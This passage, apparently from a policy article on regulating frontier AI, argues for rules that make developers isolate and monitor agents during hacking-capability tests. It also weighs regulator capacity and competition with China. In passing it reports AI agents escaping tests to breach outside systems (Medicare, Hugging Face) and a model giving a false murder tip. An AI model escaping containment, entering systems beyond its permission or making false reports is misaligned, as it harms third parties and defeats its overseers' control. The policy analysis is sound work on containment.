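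Lawmakers could fill the gap by attaching duties to an activity instead. A law could require developers that test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off to isolate the test from the internet, monitor the agents, stop if they get out, preserve the records, and tell anyone whose systems the agents enter. OpenAI has since adopted several of these precautions voluntarily. A rule would extend them to other developers and would still apply if OpenAI changed its mind.

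Such a rule needs a definition of testing that engineers can apply, because companies run AI agents for thousands of ordinary tasks every day. A rule that covered only hacking tests would have missed both the Medicare breach and Claude's false murder tip. Covering every internal agent would be expensive, so regulators might apply the strictest duties only to models without safeguards and require just monitoring and quick notice for the rest.

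### Whether regulators are up to it

A common objection to mandatory rules is that governments don't understand frontier AI well enough to write or enforce them. Experts are scarce, private companies pay more, and the technology changes faster than agencies usually work. Under SB 53, reports about rogue AI models go to an office that usually handles fires and earthquakes. Even Bonta's office, with subpoenas and a team of lawyers, says it could not get a full list of incidents from OpenAI.

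This last example suggests that access can matter more than expertise. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research needed only six days at OpenAI to establish most of what the public knows about the agents' behavior, but they were there with OpenAI's permission and worked within limits it set. A public inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to accept such limits. A dozen good inspectors might therefore achieve quite a lot, if the government could hire and keep them.

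Some rules also take less expertise to enforce than others. Judging whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon takes rare skills and a lot of guesswork, but an ordinary security auditor can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet. Regulators with few experts could begin with the simpler rules and leave harder judgments about releases until later.

### China and the models that rules don't reach

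Another objection, which President Trump shares, is that mandatory rules could make America lose its lead over China. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that binds only American companies can help their foreign competitors, though how much depends on what the rule requires.

Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and an American law makes every developer wait 21 days before releasing a finished model. The lead would shrink from about 180 days to about 159. The loss would not grow with each new model as long as developers could work on the next one while they waited. Losing 21 days is still a drawback, particularly if people who defend software have to wait too. But the loss is much smaller than the objection implies, and a company that tests early could probably avoid part of it.

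A ban on training more capable models could let a competitor without the ban catch up with American developers and overtake them. If Chinese companies and spies are trying to copy or steal American models, a law that makes developers guard those models more closely protects the American lead, even though the developers have to pay for it.

Rules on testing would probably place little burden on developers. OpenAI has already cut its frontier training off from the internet and remains one of the leading developers. Its September pause suggests that weak containment can also slow a company down.

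A related objection is that criminals will use foreign or open models that no American rule can reach. This is a serious problem for release rules, which can protect hospitals only until an open model catches up. The EU can impose conditions on foreign companies that sell there, but it can't recall an open model that people worldwide have already downloaded.

Open models do not weaken the case for rules on testing. If California or the EU had made OpenAI isolate its tests in June, Hugging Face would probably have been spared that attack, whatever models anyone in China had published. Such a law would not stop a badly run test in another country from reaching American computers in the same way. American officials would then have to rely on a foreign company to tell them what its agents had done, much as the Australian government did in September.
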